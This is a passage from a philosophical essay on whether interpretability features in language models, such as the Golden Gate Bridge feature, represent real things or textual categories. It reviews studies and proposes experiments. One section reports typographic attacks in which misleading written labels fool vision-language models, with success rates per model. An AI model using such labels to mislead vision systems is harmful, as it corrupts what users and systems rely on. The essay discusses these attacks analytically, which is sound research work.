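Critics object that naming a feature after its strongest examples leaves out most of what the feature does. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and by the study's own scoring, the text at a typical activation of the bridge feature was irrelevant to the bridge. The experiment in which Sonnet described itself as the bridge doesn't resolve this objection, because it set the feature far above its usual range.

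The feature's selectivity then depends on how we count. Suppose it fires on 1,000 tokens. It fires at strength 10 on 50 of them, all in text about the bridge. It fires at strength 0.5 on the other 950, only 50 of which are in text about the bridge.

| How we count | Share that concerns the bridge | Bridge tokens we keep |
|---|---|---|
| Every firing equally | 10% | 100 of 100 |
| Each firing weighted by its strength | 54% | 100 of 100 |
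| Only firings above a strength of 5 | 100% | 50 of 100 |

Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, which is a good reason to give them more weight. But a cut-off that makes the feature look more selective can also make it look less invariant. If a rare script or a blurred photograph produces only a weak response, the cut-off will remove it along with the irrelevant cases. Evidence that a feature is both invariant and selective is convincing only if the researchers used the same cut-off to test both.

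Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations, with different implications for what the feature represents. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present. A weak response to a text about Alcatraz would then indicate low confidence, and the feature could still be about the bridge. Or the strength might show how close the subject is to a central example. That would suit a topic better than a thing, since a passage can be slightly about the bridge, but an object either is the bridge or is not. The weak activations might also be noise, either from the autoencoder or from overlap between features.

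A pair of photographs could help distinguish the first two explanations. If strength represents confidence, a very foggy picture of the bridge should produce a weak response and a clear picture of Alcatraz should produce almost none. If strength represents closeness to a central example, the clear picture of Alcatraz should still produce a weak response, even though the bridge obviously isn't in it.

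### Pictures and models that learned from text

The question of whether a text-trained model could recognise a picture resembles one William Molyneux put to John Locke in the seventeenth century. He asked whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know them by sight if they could suddenly see. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that neuroscientists answered this in 2011 by studying people after surgery restored their sight. At first the patients couldn't match what they saw to what they had felt, but they learned to within days.

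The same paper examines language models that learned from text and then received images through an added component, while their own weights stayed fixed. Some of their neurons respond to particular things in an image and make related words more likely. Because the weights didn't change, the neurons' connections to those words must come from text. But the added component has to turn images into a form the language model can use, and if it learned to do so from captioned pictures, the captions could have supplied the match between images and text. As in Molyneux's case, the two kinds of input are easy to match after some experience of both.

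Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, avoided captioned training altogether. They compared Qwen3, a family of language models trained on text, with DINOv2, a network trained only on images. The language model received 1,024 captions from Wikipedia and the image network received the matching pictures. They then measured whether the two models treated the same items as similar:

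$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_i \cap M_i|}{k}$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of $k$ captions closest to caption $i$ in the language model, $M_i$ is the set of $k$ pictures closest to picture $i$ in the image network, and $n$ is the number of pairs. If $k$ is 10 and a dish's caption and picture share three neighbours, that pair scores 0.3.

The alignment rose when the language model was prompted to imagine seeing what the caption described and then wrote a continuation. Without this prompt, the neighbours of the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish, included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea, apparently because the model wrote about geography. With the prompt, the model wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours were other foods.

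Since neither model learned from pictures paired with captions, the way people write captions can't explain the match. A better explanation is that dishes with similar ingredients look alike and people describe them in similar ways. So the world has shaped both models but, as Landau and Keren point out, a shared structure doesn't settle what either model represents. The improvement depended on what the language model wrote. When Wang and colleagues measured only its response to the caption, asking it to "see" made the alignment worse.

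### Faces drawn in characters and code

People also draw pictures with text. A face in ASCII art consists of ordinary typed characters, such as two @ signs for eyes. SVG code lists shapes and their positions, and a browser draws them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Tarng, Goel and Kauvar describe features that respond to both kinds of drawing, in models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They present the work as preliminary.

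One feature fires on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the eyes of an ASCII face and on the circles that form the eyes in an SVG face. The researchers removed all comments from the drawings, so no label identified the eyes. An @ activates the feature only when it follows a few characters that suggest the top of a head, and an SVG circle does so only when it follows a larger circle that could be a face.

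The response depends heavily on the order of the code. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face, the response disappeared. In a dog that a person had drawn in SVG, the circle for the nose activated no nose features until they moved it after the eyes. A language model processes text from start to finish, so when it reaches an early shape, it has no information about whether a face will follow. These results therefore do not establish that the features follow the code rather than the picture. Order can also change the picture itself. SVG paints later shapes over earlier ones, so a filled yellow face would hide any eyes that came before it. A fairer test would measure the features after the whole drawing, when the model has processed all the code.

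When the researchers moved the curves of the dog's mouth away from its eyes, a feature for mouths fired most strongly on the dog's red collar. They compare this mistake to people seeing faces in clouds. The collar looks like a mouth because it is a red rounded rectangle below a pair of eyes, so the mistake makes sense if the feature responds to shape and arrangement. It would be harder to explain if the feature responded only to words that often occur near "mouth".

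Changing a feature's value can also change a drawing. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 an SVG smiley face and asked for a similar one. The original mouth is a curve that starts and ends at a height of 60 and bends towards a point at a height of 80. The height of such a curve at its middle is

$$y = \frac{60 + 2\times 80 + 60}{4} = 70$$

SVG measures height downwards from the top, so the middle of the mouth is lower than its ends, and the face smiles. If the curve bent towards a height of 60 instead, the mouth would be straight, and at 40 it would frown. The researchers had used ordinary sentences to find a feature that promotes the word "smile". When they set it to a negative value, the model drew a frown, and a less extreme value gave a straight mouth. Changing the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown.

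This is a much larger change of form than translation. The same feature affects a word in a sentence, a typed character and the numbers that define a curve, and these effects have only smiling in common. However, features that promote a word worked better for changing drawings than features that only respond to a subject, so recognising a smile and drawing one may be partly separate processes in the model.

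A drawing made of text reaches the model as tokens, not pixels, but it resembles its subject more as a photograph does. An ASCII face, unlike the word "face", has eyes above its mouth. The model may still have learned the connection from text that comes with such drawings, such as SVG files in which one circle is named "left-eye". I think the drawings count somewhat against the textual-category answer, because an uncommented list of circles isn't a passage about eyes in any ordinary sense. Defenders of that answer would need a category such as "text that mentions or depicts eyes", whose members have little in common except eyes.

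The drawings are weaker evidence that features represent things outside the text. Someone can draw an ASCII face without looking at anyone's eyes, so real eyes may have influenced the drawing only through the long tradition of drawing faces. Whether two @ signs depict eyes also depends largely on the text the model is reading. In that respect the eye feature is like the feature for errors in code.

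### Whether photographs lead beyond pixels

Photographs that trigger a feature add one more route to the argument from many routes, but a sceptic who thinks the feature only detects a list of triggers can add "or a certain arrangement of pixels" to the list. Photographs do make the list less plausible, because a model couldn't have learned it item by item. The bridge has a limited number of names, which a model can learn one at a time, but photographs of it vary continuously with the position of the camera, the light and the fog.

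An object's appearance changes with viewpoint according to geometrical rules. The Golden Gate Bridge's towers are about 227 metres tall and 1,280 metres apart. In a distant photograph taken at right angles to the road, the gap between them is about 5.6 times their height. If the camera moves round until it points at 30 degrees to the road, the gap halves to about 2.8 times their height. A model that recognises the bridge from both positions must do so despite this change, and we would explain why the two pictures belong together by describing the bridge's shape.

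The feature's response to varied pictures of the bridge is evidence that it represents more than a list of pixel patterns. But it could still represent "a picture of the bridge" rather than the bridge itself. Being a picture of the bridge is a single property, the same geometry explains it, and it is causally closer to the model than the bridge is. Coelho Mollo and Millière would also say that images aren't sufficient for content about the world without the right training. Making progress requires pictures that show one thing alongside the name of another.

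### A label on the wrong object

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reports that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches photographs with captions, has neurons that respond to a subject both in pictures and in writing. One of them, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, fires on piggy banks and on the string "$$$". The researchers could get CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod". OpenAI calls these typographic attacks.

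The neuron misfired on the dog if it represents piggy banks or finance. If it represents "a picture of a piggy bank or the string '$$$'", it responded correctly, and the error was in how CLIP used the response. We can't tell which from the response alone. CLIP's training doesn't clearly make the answer a mistake either, because a person captioning a photograph of an apple with an "iPod" note on it might well mention the iPod. We call it a mistake because we asked what the object was.

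Psychologists have long used a similar conflict in the Stroop task, where people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slower and less accurate when, for example, the word "red" is printed in blue. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested models on ten colour words in each of ten inks. When the word and the ink disagreed, CLIP chose the correct word 97.8 per cent of the time but the correct ink only about 20 per cent of the time. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same kind, chose the correct ink 5 to 6 per cent of the time. That is below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the word was evidently pulling the model's answers away from the ink.

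CLIP has information about both the word in an image and the colour of its ink, but the word has more influence. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the word's letters into a meaningless string, about 78 per cent of CLIP's answers matched the ink. They also found that images with different words were further apart in CLIP's internal space than images with different inks, and that moving an image along a direction for words changed CLIP's answers more reliably than moving it along a direction for colours.

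For objects, the conflict has become much less of a problem. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed 1,162 scenes in which a sticky note with an unrelated word is next to an object, then covered the writing to make a clean version of each. The models had to choose between the object and the word. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) includes a harder test, in which models have to identify which of 15 fonts is used to write the name of a different font. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

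| Model | Task | No misleading text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (smallest version tested) | object | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | object | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion weights | object | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | object | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | object | 99.5 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | font | 26.7 | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | font | 34.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | font | 56.7 | 29.8 |

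In the object test, CLIP scored below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so it followed the note more often than the object. Newer models do better. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that misleading on-screen text succeeded on 2.6 per cent of visual questions for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 1.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The LLaVA models are the most informative for the question of content. They all use the same image encoder, a version of CLIP that scored only 33.9 per cent on the labelled objects by itself, yet the largest LLaVA model scored 84.9 per cent. The language model couldn't have identified the object so often unless the encoder's output distinguished it from the word to some extent. A neuron that fires on both may exist alongside others that distinguish them, and the whole system can represent something more specific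 than that neuron does.

Attacks still work when the misleading text suits the scene. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) found in *QuISE* that GPT-4.1-mini was right about 99 per cent of the time on the sticky-note pictures but only 54.8 per cent of the time when a vision-language model had composed the misleading text. In *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), models had to name the country in a photograph containing misleading text. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the text 37.7 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 56.8 per cent. Following the text is a fairly reasonable policy, since a street sign is usually good evidence of where a photograph was taken.

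Lu and colleagues also tested whether the labels mislead models through their meaning or their appearance. On average, two models were right about 57.1 per cent of attacked pictures and 88.9 per cent of clean ones. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the label, changing its font or lowering its contrast raised accuracy on attacked pictures only to 64.6 per cent, recovering about 24 per cent of the lost accuracy. Removing the label or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6 per cent, recovering about 93 per cent of the loss.

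The label therefore has much the same influence however it is written, and this invariance produces the wrong answer. A model that recognises "iPod" in any handwriting is easier to mislead with a handwritten note than one that can read only print. Greater invariance doesn't always make a model's response depend more on the object itself, because it can make the model better at responding to a written name.

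No such test seems to exist for the bridge feature, though it would be simple to run one on a photograph of the Brooklyn Bridge with a note saying "Golden Gate Bridge". A strong response would be an error if the feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge being in the picture, but not if it stands for references to that bridge, because the note is one. Researchers would also have to check how the model uses the feature, for example whether raising its activation makes the model more likely to say that the Golden Gate Bridge is in the picture or only that someone has written its name.

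### Colour, size and shape

Burge's examples of constancy concern attributes such as size and lightness, not names. The closest match to these in AI research is the benchmark in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 155 models with questions about 253 pictures and videos. Most were photographs or filmed scenes, and 25 came from classic psychology experiments. A model might have to judge whether a wall has changed colour or only the lighting has changed, or whether a plate that looks oval from one side is round.

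The models averaged 72 per cent on shape, 59 per cent on colour and 58 per cent on size. They differed enormously, from below 20 per cent for some small open models to above 90 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are both now old. Larger models tended to do better. If $N$ is the number of weights in billions, the line that best fits the overall scores is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.477 + 0.120\,\log_{10} N$$

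This predicts about 60 per cent for a model with 10 billion weights and 72 per cent for one with 100 billion. But size accounted for only about 28 per cent of the variation between models, so training and design must matter a lot too.

A model can answer correctly without having perceptual constancy. Unlike a frog, it can learn from text that cars don't shrink, and so say that a car driving away hasn't shrunk without working anything out from the car's distance. Sun and colleagues suspect that models solve the shape questions with simple geometrical shortcuts, which would explain why those questions were the easiest. They distinguish functional constancy, a genuine invariance to physical changes, from correlational constancy, a by-product of what the training data happened to cover, and leave open which the models have.

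Burge's theory suggests a way to find out. Researchers could show a model unfamiliar objects whose size it couldn't know in advance, vary size and distance independently, as in the frog experiments, and look for an internal state that follows the real size. Some of the objects would have to change size, because otherwise a model that always answered "the same" would be right every time. An internal state that passed this test would be much closer to what Burge means than a feature that responds to many names. But it would be about size, not bridges, so it would support the representation of things only in the way that seeing a shape supports recognising a face.

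### Cells that respond to a name and a face

Some cells in the human brain, which neuroscientists call concept cells, respond both to pictures of a particular person and to the person's written name. The best-known example is a cell that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to the letters of her name. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) describes concept cells as appearing to represent the meaning of a stimulus, however the person experiences it. The study compared brain scans with many artificial networks and found that those trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, matched activity in the hippocampus better than those trained on one kind of input. But brain scans average over very large numbers of cells, so this doesn't show that CLIP's neurons work like individual concept cells.

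Concept cells remove one objection to the bridge feature, that it must be about words because it responds to them. The Halle Berry cell responds to the actress's written name, but we don't conclude that the person with the cell can't tell the actress from her name. A state can respond to a name and still help someone think about the person who has that name.

The cells give less support to the idea that invariance is what makes a state about a person. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* quotes the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who helped to discover them, as saying that they lie at the far end of a transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual memory-related information". Quiroga adds that the connection to memory matters, and that seeing something familiar and matching it isn't enough. Someone with a Halle Berry cell can remember her films, recognise her in the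 street and realise that they had mistaken somebody else for her. Those abilities are reasons to say that the person is thinking about the actress, and we would have the same reasons even if the cell responded only to her face.

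## Cases in which the word and the thing come apart

Translations and captioned photographs preserve both the topic of a text and the thing it refers to, so they can't show which of the two a feature responds to.

Longer texts don't separate the topic from the thing either. Researchers at Anthropic compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found that the active features overlapped more on the last sentence than on the first. For unrelated paragraphs, the overlap was greater on the first sentence. The features therefore seem to depend more on a text's content as the model reads on. But both the topic and the thing are clearer by the last sentence, so the greater overlap there could reflect the topic rather than the thing.

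To decide whether a feature represents a thing or a textual category, a case must change one while keeping the other fixed. Philosophers have collected many examples that separate things from words, but most of them don't separate things from textual categories, so they can't settle the question.

### One name for two things

"Georgia" is the name of a US state and of a country in the Caucasus. A feature for the word should respond to both uses, while a feature for the country should respond only to text about the country. A feature for the country as a topic should also respond only to that text, so this example can't distinguish it from a feature for the country itself.

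In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested how well five models distinguish things that share a name. They gave each model a sentence twice in a row and recorded its activation at the second occurrence of the name, when the model had already processed the words that follow it. They then scored how well the activations grouped mentions of the same thing together and separated them from mentions of other things, with 1 as a perfect score. For ambiguous names, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9. In Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. The activations for the two Georgias overlapped at layer 0 and were clearly separate by layer 8.

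Before scoring, Sakata and colleagues reduced the activations to the 20 dimensions that best separated the labelled things. The scores therefore show that the information is present, but not that it dominates the model's activity. A second test suggests that a model can use this information. The researchers inserted the activation for a name, such as "San Diego", into a question that asked which of two things the name referred to. Llama-2 13B answered correctly about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

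Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoder features. They used 1,112 pairs of contexts for words such as "space". The word had the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest, as in "outer space" and "the space between his teeth". They checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both contexts. In GPT-2 small, features separated different meanings better from about the sixth layer onwards. An autoencoder whose features fired at random would separate them even better, so the test also needs the pairs with the same meaning.

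These results count against the idea that the features stand for words. They don't show whether the features stand for topics or for things, because the two Georgias are different topics, and the two meanings of "space" don't involve particular things. To test that, we would need two things that writers mistake for one, so that the topic stays the same when the thing changes.

### Two names for one thing

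In the better-known reverse case, two expressions refer to the same thing. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an example from the German logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus but present it differently. Frege called the way a name presents its object the name's sense.

Suppose a model learned only from people who thought the morning star and the evening star were two different stars. If one of its features responded to descriptions of both, it wouldn't be following the writers' topics, because they believed they were writing about two things. This would be good evidence that the feature was about Venus, provided that it didn't respond to Jupiter, which writers describe in similar terms. We would learn much less if the model had a separate feature for each star, because both features could still be about Venus,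 just as an astronomer who doesn't know that the two stars are the same has two ideas of one planet.

Biology would be a good place to run the test, because biologists sometimes name one species twice without realising it. Researchers could train a model on papers published before anyone noticed the duplication, then look for a feature that responds to both names but not to closely related species.

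The available experiments use names that public sources already connect. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same thing. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly called David Guetta a DJ but said that Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, was an actor. In a preliminary test of the same model, changing the name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7 per cent of pairs. Spelling variants caused fewer problems than aliases and abbreviations.

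Nishida and colleagues also found signs that models share information across different names for the same thing. They counted how often the training text mentioned each thing under any name, and how often it used the particular name in the question. For Pythia-12B and names that are Wikipedia article titles, the total number of mentions still predicted accuracy after they controlled for the frequency of the particular name (a partial correlation of 0.148). The frequency of the particular name predicted almost nothing after they controlled for the total (−0.009). The 0.148 correlation is weak, and they didn't look inside the models.

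Sakata and colleagues did look inside their models, which scored between 0.66 and 0.8 for things with varied names. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 for the things whose names differ most, such as the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. Its answers agreed 71 per cent of the time for organisations whose alternative names are similar, but 39 per cent for those whose names are very different. A model that groups names by the thing they refer to evidently does so imperfectly, even when it could have learned from its training text which names go together.

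A model that represented every description of the same thing identically would misread some sentences. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) uses pairs such as "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos", which must both be true or both be false. Putting them after a verb such as "believes" can change that, because someone may believe that he speaks Lao without knowing that Lao is the official language of Laos. A model therefore has to represent which description the writer used, even if it also has a feature for the language itself.

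### Mentioning a name without using it

"The Golden Gate Bridge is orange" uses a name to talk about a bridge, while "'Golden Gate Bridge' has three words" mentions the name to talk about the name itself. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, call language about language "metalanguage" and treat quotation as a special case.

A feature for the name should respond equally to both sentences. A feature for the bridge should respond only weakly, if at all, to the sentence about words, although a weak response wouldn't prove much, since people may also think of the bridge when they read it. The textual category "passages about the bridge" would exclude that sentence too, but a broader category, such as "passages that refer to the bridge or contain its name", would include it. The case therefore tests only some versions of the textual view.

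No one seems to have published a test of whether a feature for a named thing responds differently when a text uses the name to refer to the thing and when it only mentions the name as a word. Models have features for word forms, which could help them process mentions. Grindrod discusses an example in which two of the features active on "growing" mark it as the "-ing" form of "grow".

The nearest causal result comes from Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), who found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that some attention heads copy individual tokens while others copy the meanings of whole words. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b and asked it to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased instead. It left out the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Disabling the heads that copy meanings made the model worse at translation, but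 it could still copy nonsense.

A model with these two routes can handle a string separately from its meaning, which it would need to do to distinguish mentioning a word from using it. But Feucht and colleagues tested the meanings of words, so their result doesn't show that anything in the model is about a bridge.

### Odysseus and a planet that wasn't there

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* explains that Frege allowed a name to have a sense without referring to anything. "Odysseus" is a standard example. A feature for Odysseus could respond to his name in Greek and English, to "the king of Ithaca", and to a picture of a man tied to a ship's mast. It could be as invariant and selective as the bridge feature.

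This is easy to explain if features stand for textual categories, since many passages are about Odysseus. Someone who thinks features are about things has to say that this one is about a fictional character, or that its function is to represent a man, though no such man exists. Neither answer is absurd. A child who is afraid of a ghost isn't afraid of ghost stories, even though only the stories exist.

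Measuring the two features' responses won't settle this, because anyone would expect the Odysseus feature to fire on text about Odysseus. But if the features for Odysseus and the bridge respond in the same way, something other than the response must explain why only one of them is about an existing object.

An honest scientific mistake is closer to the case of a real object than fiction is, because writers usually treat fiction differently from fact, and a model may too. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to the discovery of Neptune, proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, later called Vulcan. A model trained on astronomy from the 1860s might have very similar features for Neptune and Vulcan. Only the Neptune feature could be about an existing planet, and the difference would lie outside the model, in Neptune's existence and its influence on the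 texts.

### A claim that most texts get wrong

In the earlier example about painting, most passages wrongly claimed that painters repaint the whole bridge every year, and pre-training rewarded a model for making that claim as often as people did. Even a model that had the facts would be rewarded for repeating the mistake when continuing a tourist's blog, so we can't tell from its output whether it has an internal state about the bridge.

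A better test would be to have the model continue the blog, continue an engineer's report, and estimate how much paint the bridge will need next year. If an internal state is about how often painters repaint the bridge, it should be the same in all three tasks, even though the model writes different things about the repainting. If the state is about what the passage claims, it should change between the blog and the report. A capable model might have both states, in which case each view would correctly describe one of them.

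Running the test before and after fine-tuning would help assess the answer based on training history. If the state began to match the engineers' claim only after raters had rewarded accurate answers, that would suggest that fine-tuning had given it a new function. Raters who believed the popular claim should have the opposite effect.

### A thing that has no name yet

People can describe a thing before anyone has named it. A feature for the name can't respond to such a description, because the name doesn't exist yet. A feature for the thing could, but so could a feature for the topic.

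In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions for 200 ordinary nouns, each leaving out the noun itself. He compared each model's activation after a description with its activations after the right name and ten other names. A description scored 1 if the right name was the closest match, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, so guessing would average about 0.27. In the best layer, the averages were 0.76 for Qwen2-0.5B, 0.90 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.91 for Phi-3-mini. The averages hardly changed when he removed the directions most closely tied to the word itself, so the models weren't simply preparing to write the name.

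The causal results were more mixed. He copied activations from a description into a prompt that ended "This object is called". When he copied the activations for every word of the description, halfway through the models, the right name became at least several hundred times as probable as when he copied activations from a description of a different object. But this comes close to giving the model the description itself. When he copied only the last word's activation, at the same depth, the name's probability rose by no more than about 16 per cent. Another method, prompting the model to put the activation into words, did little better than guessing.

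Sometimes a model couldn't produce the name but could pick out the right description when given the name. For these objects, the match between description and name was not significantly worse than for similar objects that the model could name, although copying the description helped less. The model may therefore have something like a representation of the object even when it can't produce the name. But all these names were common words that were probably in the models' training data. Cárdenas Piepereit makes no claim about what the activations mean, and his experiment doesn't cover things that nobody has named.

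### When the model makes up the name

A language model can also invent a name. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), told GPT-4 to pick a historical person and state true facts about them under a made-up name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. In another version of the task, a model would draw a picture in typed characters, name its parts and then describe the picture using those names.

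Lederman and Mahowald's novel reference problem is a problem for the view that language models only pass on human meaning, as photocopiers do. A photocopy of "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because the original did, and they argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. But nobody had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre before the model did, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier use.

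They consider whether human intentions could give the model's output meaning. Raters' intentions don't seem necessary, because models without their feedback could probably do the task too. The makers may have built the model only to measure how probable sentences are, and a random process could have produced the prompt without any user. Appealing to the reader is more promising, but it risks attributing meaning to a frog's croak that happens to sound like "rain" and reliably comes before rain.

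Their preferred solution draws on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. On this view, the model may intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, as a novelist might. They are also somewhat sympathetic to the view that the new name refers to no one.

I don't think we need to settle this to see what the example shows about a model's internal states. Something other than the new name must keep the facts consistent, and the obvious candidate is a feature for Robespierre. Researchers could check whether such a feature is active when the model writes "Marion Starlight". They could then replace it with a feature for Danton, another leader of the French Revolution, and see whether the facts change while the name stays the same. If so, the feature works independently of the name, but a feature for the topic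 of Robespierre, rather than the man himself, would pass the same test.

"The man who led the Jacobins and died in the Thermidorian Reaction" refers to Robespierre because of what the English words mean and what happened in France. If "Marion Starlight" is short for a description of that kind, it can refer to him through public language even if no feature in the model does. The picture is different because the model has just produced the object in its own text, so there is no distant object for the feature to refer to.

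*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that language models find newly stated facts by order of mention. A question moves the model's state towards an "address", such as the one for the second fact. This address is the same in different texts, but the fact stored there depends on the text. When a prompt introduces a new name, part of what looks like thinking about the person named may therefore be a pointer to a place in the text, although that pointer can still lead to a state about the person.

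### Two lighthouses and two groups of sailors

The thing and the textual category can be changed separately, as in this invented experiment. Two lighthouses stand on a stretch of coast. Crews from the north think there is only one and call whichever one they see "Orla". Crews from the south know there are two and call the east one "Tern" and the west one "Gull". Neither group has read the other's logs.

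The east lighthouse stands above a sandbank and the west one above a reef. The logs also differ in compass bearings, depths and the timing of the flashes, but each entry includes only some of these clues. Telling the lighthouses apart would help a model trained on the logs predict what happens next to a ship, because that depends on which lighthouse the ship is near.

Researchers find a feature that fires on northern entries about the east lighthouse. It might represent that lighthouse or the textual category "northern entries about Orla". The researchers then measure how often it fires on four kinds of new entries. All the numbers here are invented.

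| Entry | Thing | Textual category | Firing rate if the feature is about the east lighthouse | Firing rate if it stands for entries about Orla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern crew, east lighthouse | same | same | 95% | 95% |
| Southern crew, east lighthouse | same | different | 85% | 10% |
| Northern crew, west lighthouse | different | same | 10% | 85% |
| Southern crew, west lighthouse | different | different | 5% | 5% |

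Translations and unrelated texts correspond to the top and bottom rows, where the predictions are identical. Only the middle rows separate the views. If $r_1$ to $r_4$ are the four rates from top to bottom, the effects of changing the thing and the category are

$$T = \frac{(r_1+r_2)-(r_3+r_4)}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{(r_1+r_3)-(r_2+r_4)}{2}$$

For a feature about the lighthouse, $T$ is 82.5 percentage points and $C$ is 7.5. For a feature that stands for the category, the values are reversed. If the rates were 95, 10, 10 and 5 per cent, both effects would be 45 points. The feature would then need both the right lighthouse and the northern way of writing about it, but it could still be about the lighthouse, as with the morning star.

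Researchers could next raise the feature's activation while the model reads southern entries about the west lighthouse, then ask what a ship would hit and what the crew calls the light. Suppose the model answers "a sandbank" in 5 of 100 trials before the change. If the feature represents the east lighthouse, that count might rise to 80, and the name should change from "Gull" to "Tern". If it represents northern entries about Orla, the name should change to "Orla", and the count might rise only to 45, because northern crews report both hazards under that name. The researchers should keep the feature within its normal range, unlike in the experiment that made Claude describe itself as a bridge.

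The rates alone wouldn't convince someone who thinks training history determines content. But the researchers control the training, so they could train a second model on logs in which the two lighthouses make no difference to what happens next. If only the first model developed the feature, that would be evidence that training had kept it because it distinguished the lighthouses. The researchers would probably have to generate the logs from a simulation, so the "things" would be simulated lighthouses, which are more like the board in Othello than like a bridge.

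### How far the category can stretch

Even if the results fit the hypothesis that the feature stands for the lighthouse, a defender of textual categories can say that it stands for a different category, made up of northern entries from the east and southern entries about Tern. If the feature then fires on a fisherman's letter about the same lighthouse, the defender can add letters to the category. No result can refute someone who is free to keep extending the category, just as no new language could refute someone who treated the feature's content as a list of triggers.

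But this freedom has a cost. Suppose that researchers test four new kinds of text, and that someone who thinks the feature is about the lighthouse gives each result a 90 per cent chance in advance. A critic who waits to see the results before drawing the category can do no better than 50 per cent. If all four predictions succeed, the evidence favours the lighthouse by

$$\frac{0.9^4}{0.5^4} \approx 10.5$$

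to one. The redrawn category fits everything that has happened so far but doesn't help anyone predict what happens next, and at that point it has stopped explaining anything. Defenders of content about things can cheat too, by calling every inconvenient response a mistake. They also need to say in advance which responses would count as mistakes.

A more careful critic could choose one category at the start, "texts that the east lighthouse helped to cause", and keep to it. This category predicts the same firing rates as the lighthouse itself, so firing rates can't rule it out, but it is an odd category. In the earlier example of the mail-sorting machine, the address on a letter determined the right bin. Nothing similar determines where a northern entry belongs, because its author would wrongly group it with every other entry about Orla. Only the lighthouse makes it correct to group the entry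 with southern entries about Tern.

One could still insist that the feature represents the log entries and sorts them by their cause. If the model only continues logs, this explains its success about as well as saying that the feature represents the lighthouse. But a model that steers a ship succeeds by staying off the sandbank, which an explanation that mentioned only logs would leave out.
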